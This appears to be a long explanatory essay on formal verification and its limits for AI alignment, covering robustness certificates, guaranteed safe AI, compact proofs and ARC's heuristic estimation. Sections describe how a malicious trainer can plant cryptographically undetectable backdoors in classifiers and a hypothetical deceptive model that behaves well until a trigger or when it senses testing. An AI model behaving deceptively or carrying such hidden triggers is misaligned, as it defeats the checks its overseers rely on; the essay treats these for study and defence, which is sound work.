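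Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that proving a system safe relative to a world model moves the problem without solving it, because people still need a reason to believe that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He says that asking for verified DNA amounts to asking for about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

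Hatfield-Dodds further argues that people can't avoid the problem by using AI to write verified software tools instead of building generally capable AI. He says such tools would lose to machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and somebody would soon turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take and carrying out the answer. He also thinks that model weights are far too numerous to reason about, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to real systems. The claim about rounding is too strong. In a small network, rounding could spoil a proof whose lower bound is 0.0000001 but is very unlikely to spoil one whose lower bound is 0.35, and researchers have since built verifiers that handle rounded arithmetic directly.

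The DNA proposal came from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and Omohundro answered Dickson at length. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. His best point is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of having to verify whatever systems already exist. Certified training is a small example. He also argued that physicists already know the laws governing everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on them. Another participant objected that such rules work because the people who follow them want a bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still build in a fault.

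Omohundro also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. He inferred that if a system really is safe, a proof of its safety exists. This does not follow, because a system may be safe in the actual world but unsafe in some other world that fits the same axioms, and then those axioms yield no proof of its safety. The theorem also puts no limit on the length of a proof, and it applies whether or not the axioms describe the world correctly.

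Somebody asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He said his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, for instance through software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak signals. This suggests he and Dickson disagree less than it first seems, because Dickson also expects proofs about code to be useful.

Ammann defends the more ambitious claim. She argues that we could show a virus can't infect a person without simulating a body, by checking every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, but if the model of protein interactions were sound, it would never pass a virus that could get in. If the test is feasible, that is because it addresses a narrower question.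 Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells, which a test for viral entry doesn't cover.

Dickson also says that advocates of these methods promise failure rates of 0%. As Martinez Suñe replied, this criticism overlooks the probabilistic bounds that the approach allows.

The objection about the world is therefore much stronger for some systems than for others. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains good candidates for proofs based on world models, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. A critic of her response complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to explain why it matters. The complaint is fair when applied to alignment, because people worry most about general-purpose systems.

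### How little the certificates cover

The images in many robustness benchmarks have 32 × 32 pixels with three brightness values each, which makes 3,072 values. Scale each value to run from 0 to 1. A certificate with ε = 8/255 reaches that far in both directions, so it covers at most 16/255 of each value's range. Its share of the whole input space is therefore at most

(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694.

Certifying 10,000 images would raise the share to about 10^−3690, and certifying a billion would raise it to about 10^−3685.

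The certificates place no constraint on the network anywhere else. Two networks can share all of them and still disagree outside, as a small change to the earlier worked example shows. There, a positive y = h2 − h1 means A, and the proof covers values of x1 only up to 1.3. Now add one unit:

h3 = ReLU(x1 − 1.3)
y′ = h2 − h1 − 100·h3

In the region that the proof covers, h3 is zero, so y′ equals y and the same proof applies to the new network. At (1.4, 0.5), just outside that region, the original network computes y = 1 and answers A, while the new network computes y′ = 1 − 10 = −9 and answers B. With more units, an engineer could do the same around any finite collection of certified regions.

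One can reply that the volume of input space is the wrong measure. Almost all of that space is images that look like television static, which no camera will produce, so it doesn't matter how a car detector labels them. We care about how the network behaves on the inputs it will actually receive, and certified accuracy gives an estimate of that. If a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, then with 95% confidence it could certify roughly 57% to 63% of new images from the same source.

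This reply is right about volume, but it replaces a proof with a statistical estimate that depends on the same assumption about later inputs as ordinary testing. An operator could instead run the verifier on every new image as it arrives. This would require one verification per decision, and each proof would show that the answer is stable but would not show that it is correct.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

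Frequency can be as misleading as volume, because a malicious trainer can make very rare inputs matter a great deal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a loan classifier for a bank. The company wants a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

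One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature of the rest. It adds a component that checks the signature and takes over the output when it is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, although someone who inspects the network may notice the extra component.

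Another construction hides the backdoor from inspectors as well. It works for certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. The backdoored inputs must be vanishingly rare among ordinary ones, or accuracy tests would reveal them.

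The 2022 paper calls this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers but admits an undetectable backdoor. Then there is a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though it has a misleading input close to every ordinary input. A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored classifier, because it isn't robust. If the verifier also certified the robust classifiers quickly and reliably, it would distinguish the two, which the cryptographic assumptions rule out. So for networks of this kind, every efficient, sound verifier must usually give an inconclusive result, even when the network is robust and has no backdoor.

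So the theorem makes some certificates unobtainable without making any of them false. Conversely, and encouragingly, if certified training reliably produces networks whose certificates are quick to check, no undetectable backdoor of this kind can work within the certified distance.

Researchers have since extended the 2022 result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the original proof for inspected networks requires a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the method to modern image networks. In one experiment on blood cell images, the trigger made a backdoored network give the attacker's chosen answer 96% of the time, compared with 19% for a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98%.

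Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend this work in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* to deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences very much. They prove that even with unlimited computing power, no one could reliably tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The backdoor key lets the trainer start from any input and construct a different one, possibly far away, that produces almost the same output. Local robustness rules out the opposite failure, in which nearby inputs produce very different outputs, so every robustness certificate for such a network could be true and the backdoor would still work.

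*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The defence builds on an old way to repair a faulty addition program. To compute x + y, one picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each request looks random, so corrupting the answer to x + y in particular achieves little, and a majority vote over many runs removes most other errors. This approach needs the correct answers to have a known structure, such as being close to a linear function, and it's far from clear that correct judgements about photographs or advice have such a structure.

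The 2024 paper also explains why randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an input, is a poor defence here. A malicious trainer can corrupt the entire neighbourhood of a chosen input. The wrong answer is then stable, and a verifier that checks only for stability would certify it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which Christiano co-wrote, shows that defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the function from scratch when the trigger is random and both sides have limited computing power. But defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which hides how a program works from people who can read its code.

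The most hopeful answer is *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026), which proves that an attacker can't install a cryptographically hidden trigger if information about it reaches the network only through the labels of training examples. If training can learn the trigger from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. But the defender has to obtain examples of the trigger first, and the result doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training.

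These constructions all require a malicious trainer, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour. They do rule out a general guarantee that someone who receives a finished network can efficiently check it for every rare bad behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that clients could instead verify the training process, including the source of its random numbers, though this is harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise.

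### Properties that hold for every input

A property proved over all possible inputs avoids the problem of coverage, and it holds whatever goal the system learned. Suppose a network sets the dose of a drug, and engineers add a final step that replaces any output above 5 units with 5. The dose is then at most 5 for every input. The proof takes one line because it depends only on the final step. It holds even if the network contains a backdoor or learned the wrong goal in training, so engineers don't have to find the trigger or identify the goal.

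The objections to robustness certificates are therefore about small input sets and missing output conditions. They don't show that input-output statements are useless for alignment.

The dose limit works because somebody knew that 5 units was safe and could express this as a condition on one number. Even this condition relies on facts outside the network, since 5 units might harm a child, or an adult who receives them every minute. Engineers would need a condition on sequences of outputs to rule out repeated doses, and a model of patients to allow for differences between them. For written advice, the only conditions that clearly exclude all harm also exclude nearly all useful advice, and a system that always returned a blank page would satisfy them.

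### What the critics reject

In the exchanges described above, Shah, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds don't call robustness verification a dead end or say that researchers should stop doing it. Shah doubted that verification could support a strong argument about worst-case behaviour, but in the same reply he said he was still excited for more research because it would remove some ways of failing.

Dickson comes closest to rejecting verification in general. He expects no strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term, and he wants people to look beyond formal verification for solutions. But his criticism is of proofs about the physical world, and he thinks engineers should keep developing tools that verify code. Hatfield-Dodds says he is "not against formal verification" and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods. Only his argument about the size and arithmetic of networks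 counts directly against robustness verification, and its strength depends on how far verifiers can scale.

The career essay raises the question of what else the same people could be doing. One commenter, who had worked on both alignment and machine learning for formal verification, thought that most people who care about the problem and would be good at formal verification could do more by working on alignment directly. This judgement about priorities would still hold if verification were moderately useful.

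In a 2019 interview excerpted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), Christiano said that he was "generally pretty psyched" about verification and adversarial training. He is most concerned about cases where a capable system understands what people want but isn't trying to help them get it. Ordinary training doesn't constrain what such a system does in a new situation, and he hoped that researchers would learn to apply worst-case methods to richer specifications. Elsewhere he has written that working out what formal contract a component of an AI system should satisfy seems relevant to alignment, but he was less excited about better tools for proving that the component satisfies it.

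## Proposals that keep the proof but change what is proved

In 2018, Christiano asked how verification could help when nobody can write down what a system should do. He wanted to rule out malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, but would tolerate ordinary mistakes. He assumed that an overseer considerably smarter than the system could look at any input and output and recognise a catastrophe. His goal was a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

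Christiano saw two obstacles to proving this. The first is the complexity of large networks, though developers might train a model to be easy to verify and choose a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. The second is the lack of a specification, which looked at first like an "unfixable deal-breaker". He suggested several ways around it but thought none of them satisfactory alone.

### Using a trusted model as the specification

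One suggestion was to let a slow, reliable model of the overseer stand in for the specification. Suppose s is a large network that people trust to score any answer to any question, and f is the fast network they want to deploy. The property to prove is

s(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in a set.

This has the same form as the learned specification in DeepMind's programme. Developers need s only while they verify f, so s can be far too slow for everyday use. A successful proof would extend people's trust in s to f on every input in the set, not only those they tried.

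Because the form is the same, the proposal can use robustness verification algorithms almost unchanged. But the verifier has to handle both networks at once. If s is 100 times the size of f, the two combined are more than 100 times the size of the network people will use.

Shah's worry went beyond the resources needed to consult s. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and he thought the ratio would grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano gave examples of properties easy enough to keep the number of queries down: those that a randomly initialised model already has, or that some close neighbour of any given model has. A random network avoids malign failures because it can't do anything competent enough to be malign. Developers need a network that still avoids them after it has learned to do useful work, and nobody has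 shown that this is easy.

Developers would also need a way to build the slow, reliable model. Christiano hoped to do this by amplification, in which some process H, such as a person answering questions, gets help from many copies of an AI system and can then answer harder questions. Given a trusted model of H, developers could construct a trusted model of H with this help, verify a fast model against it, amplify the fast model and repeat. Verification would preserve trust at each step, but the initial model of H would have to be trusted on other grounds. Christiano hoped that weaker models or a narrower range of questions would make worst-case guarantees feasible at that stage.

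### Letting the adversary cheat

Christiano also suggested doing without a specification altogether. The idea depends on treating verification as the counterpart of a search for failures. Let m(x) be the margin by which a system behaves acceptably on input x. An adversary searches a set X for an attack, which is an input with a negative margin. In optimisation terms, this search is the primal problem, and the dual problem is to find an argument that no attack exists. The simplest argument lists every input in X with its positive margin. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that list would have about 10^7398 entries.

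Verifiers get by with much shorter arguments because they let the adversary cheat. They replace X with a larger set X̂ that includes fake inputs, chosen so that the smallest margin is easy to compute or to bound. Since X̂ contains everything in X,

min of m over X̂ ≤ min of m over X.

If an adversary can't make the margin negative even when allowed to use values the network can't produce, it can't do so with real ones. In the worked example with two inputs, interval bounds in effect let the adversary choose h1 and h2 separately, which is how it reaches y = −0.2. Straight-line bounds give it less freedom. The lowest y it can then reach is 0.35, at the point (0.7, 0.2), where the bounds allow h1 to be 0.55 instead of its true value of 0.5. The true y there is 0.4, but the proof succeeds because 0.35 is still positive.

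This works because the margin h2 − h1 can be computed for any two numbers, so it makes sense for fake inputs too. Christiano likewise proposed taking a checker that recognises catastrophes, extending it to fake situations, and training an adversary against it. Nobody would have to write a specification, but the extended checker would have to judge a system's behaviour in situations that could never occur and might exist only as patterns of values inside a network. Robustness verification supplies the idea of widening the attacks, but it has nothing like this checker. Christiano added that the resulting argument would have a subtle statistical meaning and would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense.

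Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training scheme in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). "Inner alignment" is the problem of getting a model to adopt the objective it was trained on. Hubinger considers a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has publicly factored. An ordinary adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure in training, but the deployed model may well come across the factors if somebody publishes them later.

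A relaxed adversary only has to describe such an input. Hubinger, following Christiano, calls the description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates

P(an input in deployment fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input),

and training penalises the model according to the result. Christiano had wanted to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", since no model can pass a test that presupposes its failure. Hubinger's first factor makes this less necessary, because a description that almost no real input fits adds almost nothing to the penalty.

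Hubinger also considers how much reassurance a clean record gives without any of this. Suppose steps are independent, deployment resembles training, and every failure rate is equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step among m in deployment is m/(n + m + 1). After a million acceptable training steps, the risk is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and about 50% if deployment lasts as long as training. The calculation does not apply to a model that looks for signs of being tested, because such a model breaks the assumptions.

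Most of this scheme doesn't exist yet. The overseer must predict how a network would act on inputs that nobody can produce, even if the network has learned to look safe. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, so it should have all the model's knowledge, but it may also share the model's faults. One proposed remedy is to use an older version that people trust and to check often enough that the current model never becomes much more capable than it.

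### Proofs inside a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues keep both the written specification and the proof but apply them to an AI system's effects on the world. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Developers can build the AI system in any way, and it may remain a black box.

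Dalrymple and colleagues write that "many desirable safety specifications necessarily require" a world model. This concedes one of the critics' main points, that no certificate about outputs alone can show that nobody gets hurt. The concession is notable because Seshia, who had proposed the Verified AI agenda, is a co-author. They conclude that proofs need this additional component, whereas critics such as Hatfield-Dodds conclude that the component is the real difficulty.

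How difficult it is to write the world model and specification depends on the task. To translate a program from C to Rust, the world model needs only conditions on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do, and the specification mainly requires that both programs do the same thing. For an AI system that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues list "a model of the human body" as the world model.

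They grade each component on a scale. World models run from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The dose limit described earlier belongs near the top of this scale, because an output capped at 5 units stays capped whatever the world is like. The specification "the patient comes to no harm" does not belong there, because whether it holds depends on the world. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and the lower levels include various kinds of testing. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of cases it has covered, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. A robustness certificate has the logical strength of level 9 but comes with no world model.

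People are hard to predict, so the world model may list what a person might do, and the system must then be proved safe in every case. This is sound, but it can make every useful system look dangerous, as Seshia and colleagues found with rush-hour traffic.

Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world because it can't be derived from the proof.

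"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that accurate predictors can exist, but it doesn't show that people could understand one or that a verifier could use it. A trained black-box simulator reaches only level 1 on the paper's scale for world models.

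#### Bounds that stay sound when they are loose

The technique Dalrymple points to, which uses cells and ranges of probabilities, applies to a Markov decision process. Such a model gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the system takes a given action. A drone in flight is a simple example of a system that can be modeled this way.

Suppose there are three cells: on course, off course and crashed. In each step, a drone that is on course drifts off with a probability between 1% and 3%. A drone that is off course crashes with a probability between 0.1% and 1%, and otherwise returns to its course. Starting on course, it can crash within three steps in two ways, by drifting off in the first step and crashing in the second, or by drifting off in the second and crashing in the third. With the worst value in each range, the total probability is

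0.03 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006.

The best values give about 0.00002. The true risk lies between the two, and the upper bound holds however coarse the cells are. The drone may fly if the law allows a risk of 0.001, but if the limit is 0.0001, the result is inconclusive and the drone may still be safe enough. Smaller cells would narrow the ranges, much as splitting a ReLU tightens a bound.

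Robustness verification can contribute directly here. To find the range for a cell, the verifier must bound what the drone's controller will do in every state in that cell. If the controller is a neural network, this is an input-output property over a small region, which is what bound propagation handles. The ranges also depend on wind and mechanical faults, which have to come from the world model.

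The critic's worry about size still applies. If the verifier divides each variable into 10 intervals, 6 variables produce a million cells and 20 produce 10^20. Dalrymple hopes AI-assisted search can find better arguments than checking one enormous grid. Some steps would resemble branch and bound, others would use learned functions, and a small trusted program would check them all. In his plan, which became the British funding programme Safeguarded AI, a powerful AI system would submit a much smaller network and a proof that the network meets the specification in the modelled world. He has estimated the plan's chance of working in time at about 30%.

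### Proofs that use what a network has learned

Robustness verifiers use a network's architecture and weights, but no knowledge of the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer such algorithms from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing the algorithm makes proofs shorter.

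The experiment used 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network had one layer, one attention head and an internal width of 32. The goal was to prove that a network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is at least some number b. This is a global property, unlike local robustness, and there are few enough inputs to check it by running them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

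The networks had all learned much the same method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and they copy whatever they attend to, so the largest number dominates the output.

The attention head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. Gross and colleagues used this fact to prove that a network gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. The simpler inputs keep the maximum and the final number and contain at most three different numbers. For the input 5, 17, 40, 12, one of them is 40, 5, 5, 12. This reduces the work from the order of 64⁴ cases to the order of 64³. To go below 64³, they also had to use the way attention grows with the size of a number.

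| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one averaging trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick repairs a flaw that also affects interval bounds. When both terms of a sum depend on the same number, a proof that minimises each term separately may use two different values of that number, just as the interval calculation used two values of x1. Before minimising, Gross and colleagues moved the part of the second term that depends on the shared number into the first term. This doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

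They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Compact proofs could still be used this way even if they never produced a safety guarantee.

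The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities that a description of a network leaves out. A proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices slightly and multiplied them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy bound became useless. For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.001 all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it includes a reason why the errors largely cancel, and there may be no short way to state one.

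These results are modest, given that the network's task can be described in one sentence. A system with billions of parameters would have many more layers in which errors could build up, and nobody has a comparable account of what such a system has learned. Like robustness verification, the project covers every case and uses deliberately pessimistic simplifications. But Gross and colleagues designed the proofs for this kind of network, and they compare their approach to interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides the proof. The project is therefore weak evidence that existing verifiers transfer. Their theorem also allows any scoring function, but somebody still has to supply one.

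### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that the noise problem might ease if researchers accepted guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Christiano, funded their project and works on such guarantees. Its central idea is the heuristic argument, a calculation that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them.

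ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that chance directly by sampling would take around 10^18 trials, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately. A proof that used no information about how the conditions are related could guarantee only that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, because all three conditions might always occur together.

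If the conditions always occur together, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Unlike a loose certificate, which errs on the side of caution, a heuristic argument can err in either direction. ARC holds that such a link between conditions always has an explanation, and that the estimate will improve once the estimator receives it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes how this should work for a trained network. With no arguments, the estimator treats the network's weights as random and predicts that the network will perform badly. Arguments that explain the network's structure bring the prediction closer to the truth.

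#### Rare outputs

The two-input network from the worked example shows why estimates might be useful where certificates fail. If the inputs vary randomly around (1, 0.5), each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, no certificate can cover them all, because x2 is occasionally negative and y is then negative too. But whenever x1 is larger than x2, y equals 2·x2, so the chance of failure is almost exactly the chance that x2 falls more than five standard deviations below its mean, about 3 in 10 million. Someone who tested 65,536 random inputs would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 22,000.

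Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the general problem. Given a model M, a formally specified distribution D of inputs and a test C that returns 1 for the outputs of interest, estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D

when the probability is too small for sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The event was that the model would choose a particular next token, a word or piece of a word. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs, and gave each method a budget of only 65,536.

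One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare token more likely, then corrects for the change. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to values inside the network and estimates how often those values would reach the level that produces the token. The better extrapolation method splits each internal state into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones.

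Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In training, lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the failures found, while lowering an extrapolated estimate needs no example of a failure. Extrapolation could therefore do some of what Hubinger wanted from pseudo-inputs.

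These tests were far from the events that matter for alignment. They used single tokens and text made of independent random tokens, while Wu and Hilton expect worrying behaviour to involve long outputs or actions in the world. An AI system may also respond differently each time it receives the same input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses this complementary problem by estimating how often a model produces a rare output for one fixed input.

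#### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC gave its research a more concrete target, which is to match the accuracy of random sampling by reasoning from a network's structure. The average of N random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most on the order of the network's own size, that lets an estimator do at least as well in the same time. The explanation needn't make sense to a person. Because it could contain the answer to any one question, the full conjecture requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

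Such an estimator does not extrapolate from the behaviour it has examined to the behaviour it hasn't. Suppose it estimates by reasoning that the average output is 0, then checks 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It raises its estimate only to 100/2^n, whereas an estimate based on sampling would be 1. This caution is meant for models that behave well whenever somebody tests them but may not otherwise.

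By late 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on some purely mathematical problems, a proof sketch for networks with random weights, and partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) proved the result for random networks with polynomial activation functions and tested it on ReLU networks. The MLPs in the title are plain networks like the one in the worked example, but much larger.

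Cumulant propagation works through the network layer by layer, as bound propagation does, but tracks cumulants instead of limits on each value. Cumulants are summary statistics that include the mean, the variance and measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network of width n and fixed depth, the best version needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², provided ε is small enough. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε².

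With 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues' method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. They also tested the method on rare events, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples are useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The method's relative error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it still beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

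This is good evidence that analysing a network can reveal risks that sampling would miss, but only when the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights have been partly trained. They expect that an estimator for trained networks will require a record of training, from which it could identify the structure that training added.

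In an account of the plan, one ARC researcher gives another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation can hide everything about a program except what running it would reveal. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, inspecting the finished network would not be enough. For a similar reason, Goldwasser and colleagues recommended verifying the training process.

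In the same account, ARC acknowledges that it has no non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to find a network's structure and pass it to an estimator. It has spent little time on real-world inputs, which nobody can describe with a formula, or on deciding what behaviour to reward. ARC suggests building the test C from existing language models that investigate whether an output looks catastrophic, but a more capable model might fool them. The specification problem therefore remains, although ARC has ideas for dealing with it.

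Cumulant propagation resembles bound propagation but has a different origin. Wu and colleagues trace it to 2022 work by Christiano and others, and trace related methods for passing uncertainty through networks to 1999, long before researchers began verifying robustness. The resemblance suggests that layer-by-layer analysis is useful for more than one purpose, but it isn't an example of researchers applying robustness tools to a new problem.

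In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back to lead ARC, describes its agenda as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

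## What was verified from 2017 to 2026, and how each side reads it

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so its developers tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks give sensible advice. Each network takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and chooses among five pieces of advice. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers, whereas earlier specialised verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

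Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs violated conditions one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, two well-known general-purpose logic solvers failed on all of them, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

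The realistic properties took far longer to check. One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. It spent 11 hours on another property before finding a real error, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points, and the slowest proof took about four hours.

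Verifying the same networks is now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including the ones Reluplex had failed to decide, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, but most of these questions now take the leading verifier a few seconds, which hardware alone doesn't explain.

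### What the worst case allows

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check this clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

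The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only when the inputs satisfy every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays below n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction also has to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The component printed in the 2017 paper for this purpose accepts 0.5, but this is easy to fix. The specification can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which for x from 0 to 1 is true only at 0 and 1.

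Because verification is NP-complete, a fast method for every network would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, proving that P = NP. NP-completeness does not establish how slow the worst cases must be, so theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that solving 3-SAT with v variables takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in v. A 3-SAT problem with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with roughly c + 2v hidden units. A known lemma lets theorists assume that c is proportional to v, so the network's size is also proportional to v. Under the hypothesis, worst-case verification time must therefore grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

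In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n.

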